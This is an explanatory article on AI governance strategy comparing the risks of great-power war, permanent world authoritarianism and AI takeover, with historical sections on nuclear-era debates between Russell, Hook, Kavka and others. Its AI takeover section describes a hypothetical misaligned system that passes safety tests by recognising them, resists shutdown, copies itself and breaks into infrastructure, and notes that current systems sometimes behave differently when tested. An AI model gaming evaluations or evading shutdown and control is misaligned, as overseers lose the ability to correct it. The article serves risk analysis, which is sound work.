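# Weighing global war, permanent world authoritarianism and AI takeover against one another in AI governance strategy

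## What are the three dangers, and why do the remedies conflict?

AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, along with research on improving them. Some of this research compares broad strategies for dealing with AI that would outperform people at nearly everything. For example, a government might try to build such AI before its rivals do, or many governments might agree to stop building it. Researchers judge these strategies largely by which disasters they would prevent, above all a war between great powers, a world regime that nobody can remove, and a takeover by AI systems with goals that nobody intended. A strategy that makes one of these disasters less likely often makes another more likely, so anyone choosing a strategy has to weigh the three dangers against each other.

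### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary slightly. Barnett and Scher (2025) have in mind AI that could replace any human remote worker. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, is a research agenda from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use a stricter definition, under which AGI matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. They add that a few researchers think AI has already reached that level.

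Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at everything that matters strategically, including science, the economy and war. The glossary in Barnett and Scher's agenda compares it with humanity as a whole, so a machine that could only beat any single expert would not qualify. AGI could lead to superintelligence quickly because it could do AI research, and each improvement in AI would speed up further research. Researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. Whoever started one first might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to wipe out any advantage.

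Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard. First, developers train systems partly by rewarding them for good results, but the reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Second, many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act quite differently in the outside world. Even an aligned system may serve tyrants, if they are its developers or users.

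An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what the future could have been. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, calls a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but civilisation can eventually recover, as it did after the Black Death, and existential if full recovery is impossible. Billions of people could survive an existential catastrophe but live under a regime that had closed off every better future. The related term lock-in means that values or institutions become fixed for a very long time, possibly forever.

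### The three dangers

Great-power war is war between the strongest states, above all those with nuclear weapons. AI matters here mainly because it could shift the balance of power fast. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers what could happen if the United States set out to build superintelligence first. China and Russia rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter attack. The finished American system might remove that threat by locating their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. If their leaders came to believe this, they would have to act before the system was finished, while they still had a deterrent. They might order a cyberattack or a conventional missile strike on American data centres and chip factories, hoping that a limited attack would bring only a limited response. If they were wrong, the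 exchange could turn nuclear. This would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

War could also start without anyone planning it. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) warned that AI could make a crisis escalate faster than humans could manage. An AI race could also aggravate the existing dispute over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war.

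Stable global authoritarianism is an unaccountable regime that rules the whole world and that nobody inside or outside it can remove. Past dictatorships have fallen to revolts, coups and foreign armies, but AI could prevent all three. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system strong enough to give a state dominance abroad would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, and that a race would push the work into secrecy, away from public scrutiny. If a government project built superintelligence first, and the system were perfectly aligned with the people in charge, the leader could use an emergency to suspend elections. Ordinarily that takes the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom may refuse, but autonomous weapons and AI staff could do their work. Dafoe's agenda adds better lie detection, social manipulation and sensors everywhere, which the regime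 could use to find conspirators early. The project's decisive strategic advantage would also let the leader dictate terms to every other state, leaving no foreign army to intervene.

Forethought's working note *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government organically, without a coup. A world government becomes a tyranny when it answers to no one, and it becomes permanent world authoritarianism when nobody can remove it either. By the same reasoning, a human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a state, falls short of this danger as long as other states remain free and strong enough to resist.

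In an AI takeover, AI systems with unintended goals gain control of the world and people cannot regain it. Barnett and Scher call this loss of control, meaning that humanity loses its ability to steer the future. It might start with a company training a system that picks up the wrong goals. The system passes its safety tests, partly because it can recognise them as tests. Rendall and colleagues report that today's leading systems frequently can, and that they sometimes adjust their behaviour. The company then sets thousands of copies to work designing the next generation, which is far more capable but has goals no better than the first. Being switched off would defeat almost any goal, so the new systems have a reason to prevent it. They copy themselves across the internet, break into critical infrastructure, and persuade some of the people who might stop them not to. By the time the developers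 try to shut everything down, they no longer can.

None of this requires malice or consciousness. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers whose hydroelectric project floods an anthill, though they have nothing against ants. The paper also cites investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that rule-breaking has already happened.

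### A war is an event, the others are end states

Global war is an event, whereas permanent authoritarianism and AI takeover are end states. Like extinction, they are permanent by definition, since people cannot remove the regime or regain control from the AI. A war does terrible harm in itself, and then the survivors go on to some further state. They may recover, die out, live under a world empire that the victor sets up, or lose control to AI systems that a desperate government put in charge of its weapons before anyone had aligned them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats conflict this way, as a set of channels to catastrophe. It examines whether smaller wars raise the chance of a great-power war and whether they increase the expected harm from loss of control over AI.

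The distinction affects how the dangers compare. If "war" includes the harm of any permanent regime that follows it, someone who also counts every permanent regime under authoritarianism has counted the postwar ones twice. Leaving those regimes out of "war" makes war look like something the world always recovers from. Grey and Segerie come close to this when they give nuclear war as an example of a recoverable catastrophe and a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" as an example of an existential one. They are only giving examples, but a reader could easily take the pair for a ranking. One way to avoid both errors is to compare end states only with each other, and to judge a war by its direct harm plus the chance that it leads to each end state.

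### Where the grouping comes from

The three-way wording comes from *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), published by the research organisation Convergence Analysis. It compares cooperative development under regulation, a Western drive for strategic advantage, and a global moratorium. Martin, Bullock and Katzke wrote that strategists need some ordering of outcomes to trade off "the risk of global war, stable global authoritarianism, misaligned AI takeover" and other threats. Their own ordering ranks end states such as extinction and authoritarian lock-in, and does not list war separately.

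The idea is older than the phrase, since Dafoe's 2018 agenda already listed robust totalitarianism, great-power war and misaligned superhuman AI together. Its fourth entry was value erosion, in which competition keeps forcing everyone to give up things they care about to keep up. Dafoe's later overview, also titled *AI Governance*, is the first chapter of Bullock, Chen and colleagues' *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. It calls the four entries "risk clusters" and widens the authoritarian one to include inequality and social turbulence, which could destabilise democracies and lead to something worse.

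Barnett and Scher, who name the Convergence comparison among the closest earlier work, use almost the same list of loss of control, war and authoritarian lock-in in their May 2025 agenda. They add misuse, in which malicious or careless people cause a catastrophe with AI, such as a small group building a biological weapon. Misuse affects the trade-off even when a list omits it, because fear of misuse is a main reason for wanting very few people to hold the most capable systems. Rendall and colleagues instead describe a triple risk of war, loss of control and being overtaken by a rival. Being overtaken overlaps with world authoritarianism only if the rival would establish authoritarian rule over the world.

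### Why no strategy can simply minimise all three

The remedies conflict largely because the dangers depend on how many independent groups hold advanced AI. Reducing that number to one would remove the rivalry that could lead to a great-power war, but it would also leave nobody able to challenge that group if it set up a permanent world regime. Each additional competitor adds to the risk of AI takeover because it may neglect safety, yet an authority strong enough to restrain them all could also abuse its power. Similarly, a country that develops AI quickly may stay ahead of a dictatorship but has less time to work on alignment.

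Supporters of racing want to reach AGI or superintelligence before an authoritarian state does, and they accept less caution to do so. Katzke and Futerman object that a race makes an attack more likely, leaves less time for safety work and concentrates power in the winning country.

Merging several AI projects into one would end the racing between them. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) find it unclear how merging would affect the race with China. They tentatively guess that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

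A halt would be an internationally enforced stop to frontier AI development until it can safely resume. Its main aim is to prevent AI takeover, but it would also remove one reason for states to race. Barnett and Scher favour a halt but concede that the systems for shutting down AI projects worldwide could serve authoritarian ends. They think careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce that risk. Enforcement could also lead to war if a nuclear-armed state refuses to comply.

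Leaving development to many firms, roughly as happens now, keeps any one group from holding all the power, but it also leads to competition between firms and the spread of dangerous systems. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, an essay that argues against concentrating power, concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to coordinate.

The table shows whether each measure plausibly raises or lowers each risk. Nobody has measured these effects, and several depend on how other states respond.

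| Measure | Great-power war | Stable global authoritarianism | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing ahead of a rival | Up: the rival may strike first | Down if the rival would have ruled as a tyrant; up if the winner does | Up: less time for alignment |
| Merging projects into one | Unclear: rivals may speed up or not | Up: one group holds the technology | Down, if the project uses the reduced competition to be careful |
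| Enforcing a worldwide halt | Down while states comply; up if one refuses | Up if someone abuses the powers of enforcement | Down while the halt lasts |
| Leaving development to many firms | Unclear: rivalry between states goes on | Down: power stays dispersed | Up: firms race and dangerous systems spread |

The choice would be much easier for someone who could rule out one of the dangers. Someone who did not fear AI takeover would have far less reason to want a halt, and the main objection to a single merged project is the risk of tyranny. Alignment research lowers the risk of AI takeover without putting anyone in charge of the world, but it could make tyranny easier, since systems that reliably do as they are told would also suit a dictator who worries that soldiers might refuse an order.

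## How did earlier thinkers weigh nuclear war against world tyranny?

Thinkers of the early nuclear age already faced two of the three dangers, a war that could destroy civilisation and a tyranny that could spread across the world. In October 1945 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would prefer an atomic war to worldwide rule by a government like that of the Nazis, but by 1958 he preferred Communist rule of the world to a nuclear war. Critics challenged him both times, and philosophers later turned the dispute into a formal problem about choosing between disasters.

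### Threatening a war to prevent a larger one

Russell told the House of Lords in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb within a few years, and that far stronger fusion bombs would follow. His forecast was better than that of the American general Leslie Groves, who had predicted that the Soviets would not have a bomb before 1965, if ever (Lackey, 1984, *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*). Russell thought that once both sides had the bomb they would eventually fight a war that would ruin them both, and that only a world authority in control of the major weapons could prevent it. He therefore wanted the West to use its few years of advantage to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control, and to threaten war if it refused.

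Lackey reads this as a utilitarian argument, one that judges an act by the total good and harm it does. A one-sided atomic war in the 1940s would kill many people, but a two-sided war later would kill far more. If those were the only alternatives, the early war would be the lesser evil.

Scholars still dispute how far Russell went. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes a call to attack outright from a call to attack unless the Soviets accept international control. Perkins finds that Russell publicly made only the conditional threat and, from 1945 to 1947, expected it to work. In December 1947, for example, Russell said he was inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce, and that if it did not, the world might survive the war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, likewise concludes that Russell meant the threat to prevent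 a war.

Events in 1948, including a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia, shook Russell's confidence. That May he wrote privately to an American professor, Walter Marseille, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he still endorsed threatening it. In November he told an audience at Westminster School in London that continued Soviet aggression would leave three alternatives: war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and thought the choice between the other two was clear.

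The plan assumed that the West could win quickly, but Lackey shows that this was doubtful. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948. In a practice night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one American bomber completed its mission as planned. The Red Army could have responded to an atomic attack by occupying Western Europe, which would have spread the domination that Russell wanted to prevent. Russell could not have known these figures because the size of the stockpile was secret, but Lackey faults him for not allowing for his ignorance.

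The two scholars later disagreed about whether Russell's optimism excuses him. Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, argued that a conditional plan to do something terrible is wicked however unlikely the planner thinks the condition is. A threat also works only if the other side believes it, so Russell's policy needed either a bluff that Stalin might see through or a real commitment to mass killing. Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, replied that Russell believed humanity could not survive long without international control of atomic weapons, and that a slight risk of doing something terrible may be worth taking to avert a near-certain catastrophe. That defence depends on the claim that catastrophe was nearly certain, and more than seventy-five years have passed without either international control or nuclear war.

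### The forecast that failed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which ended talk of a quick, one-sided war. In "The Future of Mankind", an essay in his 1950 collection *Unpopular Essays*, Russell forecast that, unless something quite unforeseeable intervened, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, a catastrophic loss of population would return the survivors to barbarism, or a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons would unite the world.

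Russell wanted the third even though he expected such a government to begin as a tyranny. The BRS Quarterly, published by the Bertrand Russell Society, quotes his reason from the same collection, which is that in history some kind of government has almost always come first and attempts to reconcile it with personal liberty have come later. His choice between tyranny and war therefore depended on the kind of tyranny. He would accept a harsh world government that might improve, but in the 1940s he would not accept a Soviet one.

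None of the three outcomes came about, as UnHerd (2021) noted when the forecast recirculated online. The superpowers deterred each other for four decades. By the late 1960s each could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Russell had not expected a stand-off to become more stable. In a 1959 book he compared the stand-off to Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. They may avoid a crash a few times, he wrote, but eventually neither will be able to bear the shame of swerving. Lackey found no earlier use of this comparison in writing on nuclear strategy, but thinks the book's greatest weakness is that it does not analyse mutual deterrence.

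According to Perkins, the fourth alternative that Russell undervalued in 1948 was peaceful coexistence. Russell had come close to it in 1945. In the article where he first proposed an ultimatum, he also described a fallback, an American-led alliance that would protect its members against attack while the United States kept its monopoly of the bomb. NATO, founded in 1949, closely resembled this alliance.

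The danger may have been large even though the forecast failed. If the chance of a nuclear war before 2000 had been one in three, the world would still have been more likely than not to escape, and Perkins credits the escape partly to luck. The important mistake was leaving coexistence out of the alternatives. Someone who believes that the only alternatives are a small war now, a huge war later and submission has a strong reason to issue an ultimatum. Most of that reason disappears if coexistence is also possible and has a decent chance of lasting.

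### Total destruction or total rule

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers gave equal weight to the dangers of total destruction and total rule in a 1958 book on the atomic bomb, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*. By total rule he meant a totalitarian state that uses terror to extinguish freedom and human dignity. He did not treat survival as the highest good, because total rule would take away what makes life worth living. He thought free people might have to risk destruction rather than submit, but that no calculation could tell them in advance when to do so. He hoped a moral change in politics would keep the choice from arising. Unlike Russell, he was not ready to unite the world by pressure. In an earlier book on history, he had favored a world order that states create by agreement over a world empire in which one power keeps the peace by force.

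Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly* reports that Hannah Arendt, a former student of Jaspers, said a man may choose between liberty and death for himself, but not for the whole human race. People who die resisting a tyrant can hope that others will live in freedom afterwards, but extinction would leave nobody to be free.

By this time Russell had changed his mind. In early 1958 he helped to launch the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. *Christianity Today* quoted *Time* magazine's summary of his position, that disarmament would probably bring Communist domination but that this was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. The firmly anti-Communist American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked this view in the *New Leader*. The Russell Archives' catalogue dates Hook's opening article, "Foreign Policy for Survival",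 to 7 April. The exchange ran until July, when the magazine published Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

Russell argued that Communist rule of the world would be horrible but would not last forever, because earlier tyrannies had softened or fallen. Nobody, he thought, could recover from extinction. Hook thought the West could probably avoid both disasters by staying armed and being willing to fight. He argued that if the West announced it would rather surrender than fight, it would invite the Soviets to demand surrender.

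Hook (1962) later gave three reasons for doubting that people could overthrow a Communist world regime. Resistance movements under Hitler had drawn strength from countries that were still free or hostile to him, and under a world regime there would be no such countries. Communist dictatorships also set up fake underground groups to destroy the real ones. Finally, a regime with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its rebels or face immediate destruction. Anyone who had favoured disarming because they thought nuclear war was not survivable would then have the same reason to comply.

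Surrender would not guarantee survival either, since the West might end up "both Red and Dead". This worry became more credible in 1969, when two nuclear-armed Communist states, the Soviet Union and China, fought on their shared border. Hook also called it absurd to think that war and surrender were the only options, because the balance of terror might last until both sides disarmed under inspection. The balance did last, and although full disarmament has not followed, his forecast was better than Russell's.

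Hook liked to remind readers of Russell's earlier threats, but Russell could have switched sides without any change in his values. According to Hayhurst, Russell said in 1947 that since the war he had been as anti-Russian as anyone could be without seeming insane. In March 1950 he still preferred war to the Kremlin ruling the world. The Soviet atomic bomb test alone did not soften him, and Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, notes a considerable delay before his anti-Communism eased. Perkins places the change after Stalin's death and the arrival of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, both in 1953. Stalin's death made Soviet rule look more likely to improve, and the hydrogen bomb made war look much worse.

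### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

Hook and Russell both wrote as though they knew roughly how likely each disaster was. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka asked what it would be rational to do without that knowledge. He published his answer in 1980 and a book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, in 1987.

Kavka considered a superpower that must either keep threatening nuclear retaliation or give up its nuclear weapons unilaterally. Keeping the threat carries a smaller risk of the worse disaster, nuclear war, while disarming carries a larger risk of the lesser disaster, domination by its rival. He assumed that people can tell which disaster is worse and which is more likely, but cannot reliably estimate by how much.

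The standard rule for risky choices is to maximise expected utility. For each option, one multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the best total. Let p be the chance of war under deterrence and q the chance of domination after disarmament, and let W and D be the harm that war and domination would do. Ignoring other outcomes, deterrence is better when

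pW < qD, or equivalently W/D < q/p.

Deterrence is better if the ratio of domination's likelihood to war's is greater than the ratio of war's harm to domination's. Kavka's rankings establish only that both ratios are greater than 1. If domination is ten times as likely as war and war is three times as bad as domination, deterrence does less expected harm. If the two numbers are swapped, disarmament does. Both cases fit the rankings, so the rankings alone are not enough to apply the standard rule.

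Maximin, another well-known rule, needs no probabilities. The chooser picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here means disarming. That would still be the choice if the chance of war were one in a billion and domination were almost certain. Kavka found this implausible because it ignores what the chooser knows about which disaster is more likely.

Kavka illustrated the problem with a patient who has a rare disease that may leave him paralysed for life. A drug would almost certainly cure the disease, but it sometimes kills. The doctor can give only vague estimates, but they show that death from the drug is less likely than paralysis without it. The patient thinks death is worse than paralysis, but regards both as disasters compared with a healthy life. Kavka thought it reasonable to take the drug, because it gives the patient his best chance of avoiding disaster.

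The disaster avoidance principle generalises this case. When someone must choose between potential disasters and can rank but not measure how likely and how bad they are, it is rational to choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. Kavka limited the principle to cases like the patient's. All the disasters must be extremely bad, so that escaping them altogether matters more than which one occurs. The worse disaster must not be on a completely different scale from the lesser one. The probabilities must be neither negligible nor very far apart.

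The principle favours deterrence when applied to the superpowers. Kavka held that war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after unilateral disarmament, so keeping the deterrent gave the better chance of avoiding both. He concluded that a utilitarian could accept nuclear deterrence. Deterrence still posed a separate moral puzzle, because it requires a government to intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out. Kavka replied that such seemingly evil intentions "may pave the road to heaven" if they prevent the attack and nobody has to act on them. Lackey's later argument with Perkins shows that he did not think a murderous intention was acceptable just because it was unlikely to be acted on.

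### The objections

Lackey's main objection was that the size of the disasters matters too much to leave out. In *Immoral Risks* (1985), he compared a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence with a one-sided nuclear attack on a country that had disarmed. He calculated that deterrence passes the utilitarian test only if the two-sided war is more than fifteen times less likely than the one-sided attack. He did not believe it was, so he concluded that utilitarians should reject deterrence.

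The formula above shows how the two philosophers can reach different conclusions. Suppose the chance of war under deterrence is 1 per cent, the chance of an attack after disarmament is 5 per cent, and the war would be fifteen times as bad as the attack. Disaster is a fifth as likely under deterrence, so a chooser who has only the rankings and follows Kavka's principle would choose deterrence. Yet the expected harm of deterrence is three times that of disarmament (0.01 × 15 = 0.15, against 0.05 × 1 = 0.05).

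Kavka and another philosopher, Russell Hardin, challenged Lackey's case for disarmament in 1983, and Lackey answered them in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Kavka's principle most directly supports the reply that nobody had reliable enough estimates to apply a threshold of fifteen. But if nobody could estimate the probabilities, it is not obvious that anyone could rank them. Lackey later said that people who defended deterrence by calling war very unlikely had no rational grounds for thinking so. Separately, Lackey's comparison covers only a nuclear attack on a disarmed country, whereas Kavka was worried about domination, which could follow from a threat alone.

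The ranking is even less certain because it may depend on the time period considered. A government has to maintain deterrence every year, so a small annual risk of war accumulates, much as Russell's comparison with Chicken suggests. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in fifty years is about 40 per cent. Someone who ranked war as the less likely disaster over the next few years might have to reverse the ranking for the next century.

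McMahan (1986) sets out a rival rule of making the worst outcome as unlikely as possible. That rule favours disarmament if disarming reduces the chance of nuclear war. It is most attractive if a war might cause extinction, because the worst outcome would then be on a different scale from a period of foreign rule, and Kavka's own conditions would not be met. McMahan also warns that the old question of whether it is better to be "red" or dead oversimplifies, because policies only change the chances of Soviet domination and nuclear war and don't offer a straight choice between them.

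| Rule | Advice | Verdict in Kavka's case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Choose the best total after weighting outcomes by probability | Depends on the numbers; Lackey's favour disarming |
| Maximin | Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome | Disarm |
| Disaster avoidance (Kavka) | Make it least likely that any disaster happens | Keep the deterrent |
| Avoiding the worst (McMahan) | Make the worst disaster least likely | Disarm, if that makes war less likely |

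### Would the tyranny end?

Much of the disagreement is about how long a tyranny would last. Suppose humanity has a thousand generations ahead of it, a nuclear war would prevent all of them, and a generation living under world tyranny loses as much as one that never exists. The last assumption is extreme, though not far from Jaspers's view. If the tyranny lasts two generations, the war is 500 times as bad, and deterrence does less expected harm only if domination after disarming is more than 500 times as likely as war. If the tyranny lasts all thousand generations, the two disasters are equally bad, and deterrence does less expected harm whenever domination is more likely than war.

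This is why both sides in 1958 cared so much about whether people could outlast or overthrow Communist rule. The editorial *Quick and the Dead* described Russell as campaigning for the West to risk "temporary dominance" by the Soviet Union, and his case would have been far weaker if that dominance were permanent. Russell could point to every past tyranny that had softened or fallen. Hook used his three reasons to try to show that a nuclear-armed world regime would be different.

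The Soviet Union softened after Stalin, and it dissolved in 1991 without a war between the superpowers. This supports Russell's belief that even a brutal regime can change. But the Soviet Union never ruled the world or had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and its citizens could compare their lives with those in freer and richer countries. Its fall is therefore weak evidence about Hook's case, a regime with no rivals left.

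## Which outcome would be worst, and could it be undone?

Most deaths from a nuclear war would come within a few years, after which the survivors might rebuild. A world tyranny might kill fewer people but never end. An AI takeover might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive with no influence over their future. Any ranking of the three depends on whether people could recover from each one, and on how much future generations matter compared with people alive today.

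### Recovery from nuclear war

The largest catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people, according to a passage by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Bet On It's *The Misanthropic Magisterium*. He put the death toll at about 60 million for World War II and 25 to 50 million for the 1918 flu pandemic.

A nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill far more. The explosions and fallout would kill people in and around the targets. Some soot from burning cities might also reach the stratosphere, where no rain falls to wash it out. There it would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modeled the effects on climate, crops and fisheries. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after an American-Russian war, most of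 them from hunger, and more than 2 billion after a war between India and Pakistan.

Other scientists expect less cooling. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires from a regional nuclear war and found that most of the soot would stay too low in the atmosphere to cool the planet much. The famine estimates also assume that countries stop trading food. The death toll of a large war is therefore uncertain by billions, and nobody can resolve this uncertainty by experiment.

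Many people would survive even under the higher estimates of deaths. If 5 billion of today's roughly 8 billion people died, about 3 billion would remain, as many as were alive in 1960. If 99 per cent died, 80 million would remain, far more than lived on Earth when farming began. They would have books, seeds and the metal in ruined cities, and southern countries such as Australia and New Zealand could probably keep growing food. However, earlier generations have already burned much of the most accessible coal and oil, and the survivors might keep fighting. Recovery looks likely but not certain, and there is no precedent to judge by because industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide.

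The philosopher Derek Parfit explained in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why the chance of recovery matters so much. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent all future generations. On this view, a war that people recover from is far less bad than a catastrophe that can't be undone, and war matters mostly because it could lead to one. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would instead think that a war that kills 5 billion is worse than a tyranny that kills 100 million, however long the tyranny lasts.

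A war could make a permanent end state more or less likely. Wartime emergency powers could help a future tyrant, for example, but the destruction of chip factories and data centres would delay advanced AI, perhaps for decades. Only the change in this risk should be attributed to the war. Suppose the chance of eventually reaching a permanent end state is 15 per cent without a war and 25 per cent after one. In addition to the deaths, the expected loss from the war is then a tenth of what the future could have been. If the chance rises only to 16 per cent, the long-term loss is ten times smaller. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this change, so people who agree about the famine can still disagree widely about how bad the war would be.

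### What has ended dictatorships so far

The economist Bryan Caplan made the case for worrying about permanent tyranny in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century but needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power. They used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If so, a ruler who could never lose power might remain just as brutal.

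The main totalitarian regimes did not last long. In extracts from the chapter posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inherent or accidental. If totalitarianism always collapses by itself, he thinks it probably does not count as a global catastrophic risk. If those regimes fell by chance, future dictators could learn from their failures and stay in power much longer.

Foreign armies have ended several totalitarian regimes, including Nazi Germany after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population, after four. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession as the forces that have brought such regimes down. Internal resistance often depends on defectors from the regime. Crowds rose against the Romanian dictator Nicolae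 Ceaușescu in December 1989, and his rule collapsed once the army changed sides.

Succession has more often softened regimes than destroyed them at once. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan argues in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that this happens because stable regimes attract cautious careerists, who after two generations vastly outnumber the bloodthirsty true believers. He thinks Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms came shortly before the Soviet collapse, mostly fits the description of a careerist.

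The pattern does not always hold. The struggles that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao both produced more reform-minded leaders, but *A Hard Act to Follow* (Torigian, 2023) attributes those leaders' victories to prestige, manipulation and coercion, so a harsher rival might also have won. North Korea's Kim family has passed power from father to son twice and has ruled for more than 75 years.

Caplan thinks a totalitarian state faces a dilemma over succession. It could protect its future leaders from doubt by cutting them off from foreign ideas, but then it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals. Caplan therefore considers any move towards world government the main political danger, and any technology that helps solve the problem of succession the main technological danger. In Econlib (2008) he warned that people who turn to world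 government to prevent other catastrophes could easily help bring about totalitarianism.

### How AI could make a regime last

AI could weaken each of the forces that ended earlier dictatorships, though each might survive in some form.

| What ended past regimes | How AI could remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | One state gains a decisive lead and conquers or coerces the rest | Nuclear deterrence, if AI cannot defeat it |
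| Revolt | Surveillance finds organisers before they can act | New tools that help people share information |
| Elite defection | Autonomous weapons and AI staff replace soldiers and officials | Quarrels over who may instruct the AI systems |
| Succession | The ruler lives much longer or leaves an AI system in charge | Errors in the goals of that system |

Economic change could weaken revolt further. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. If AI systems did nearly all the work in such an economy, people could no longer pressure a ruler by striking.

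Succession is a dictator's hardest problem. Caplan, in a chapter excerpted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, suggests that a regime might defend itself with genetic tests, since genes have some influence on political orientation. Such tests could at best make a disloyal successor less likely. 80,000 Hours describes a more complete solution, in which the dictator puts an AI system in charge of the armed forces, surveillance and cybersecurity and instructs it to carry on after the dictator's death.

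*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that such an arrangement could be extraordinarily stable. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors read the founding texts differently. With AGI, an institution could store a detailed digital specification of its values, together with AI systems able to apply those values to new situations. It could keep copies in many places, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If it kept three copies, and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting a particular item between checks, at least two would fail together only about three times in a million. More copies would make a wrong majority rarer still. The paper concludes that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could then interrupt the institution. An institution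 powerful enough to prevent both could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

Claims that a regime would be permanent need to be this precise because small risks of collapse add up over long periods. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending each century would be far more durable than any government in history. It would last 10,000 years on average, but its chance of surviving 100,000 years would be only about 1 in 23,000. Ten thousand years of tyranny would be terrible for everyone who lived through it, but if humanity had millions of years ahead of it, a free society could still exist for nearly all of that time. A regime could close off the whole future only if its risk of collapse were close to zero.

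The philosopher Toby Ord calls permanent world authoritarianism an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia". 80,000 Hours says that a truly perpetual regime of this kind could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse.

Holden Karnofsky, whose Cold Takes blog series argues that this may be the most important century in history, calls lock-in a weak point of that argument in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He admits that his main discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years is "pretty hand-wavy" and lacks an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-In* supplies much of the missing technical argument, but it mostly shows what a dominant institution could do. A dictator would still have to become dominant and then choose to fix every value permanently. 80,000 Hours rates stable totalitarianism below its top priorities because the path to it involves several unlikely steps.

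To hand the state over to an AI system, a dictator would also have to solve alignment. A small error in the system's goals would be copied as faithfully as everything else, and the dictatorship might turn into an AI takeover. A dictator who feared this might keep human successors, which would leave some chance of reform, as in past dictatorships.

Readers of Caplan's Econlib post disagreed about what would happen to a world government without foreign enemies. One pointed out that a despot would lose the usual excuse for emergency powers. Another expected such a government to last because its subjects would have nothing to compare it with, and cited ancient Egypt, which lasted for thousands of years. But Egypt's dynasties fell and its borders shifted, so it is better evidence that a culture can last that long than that a single regime can.

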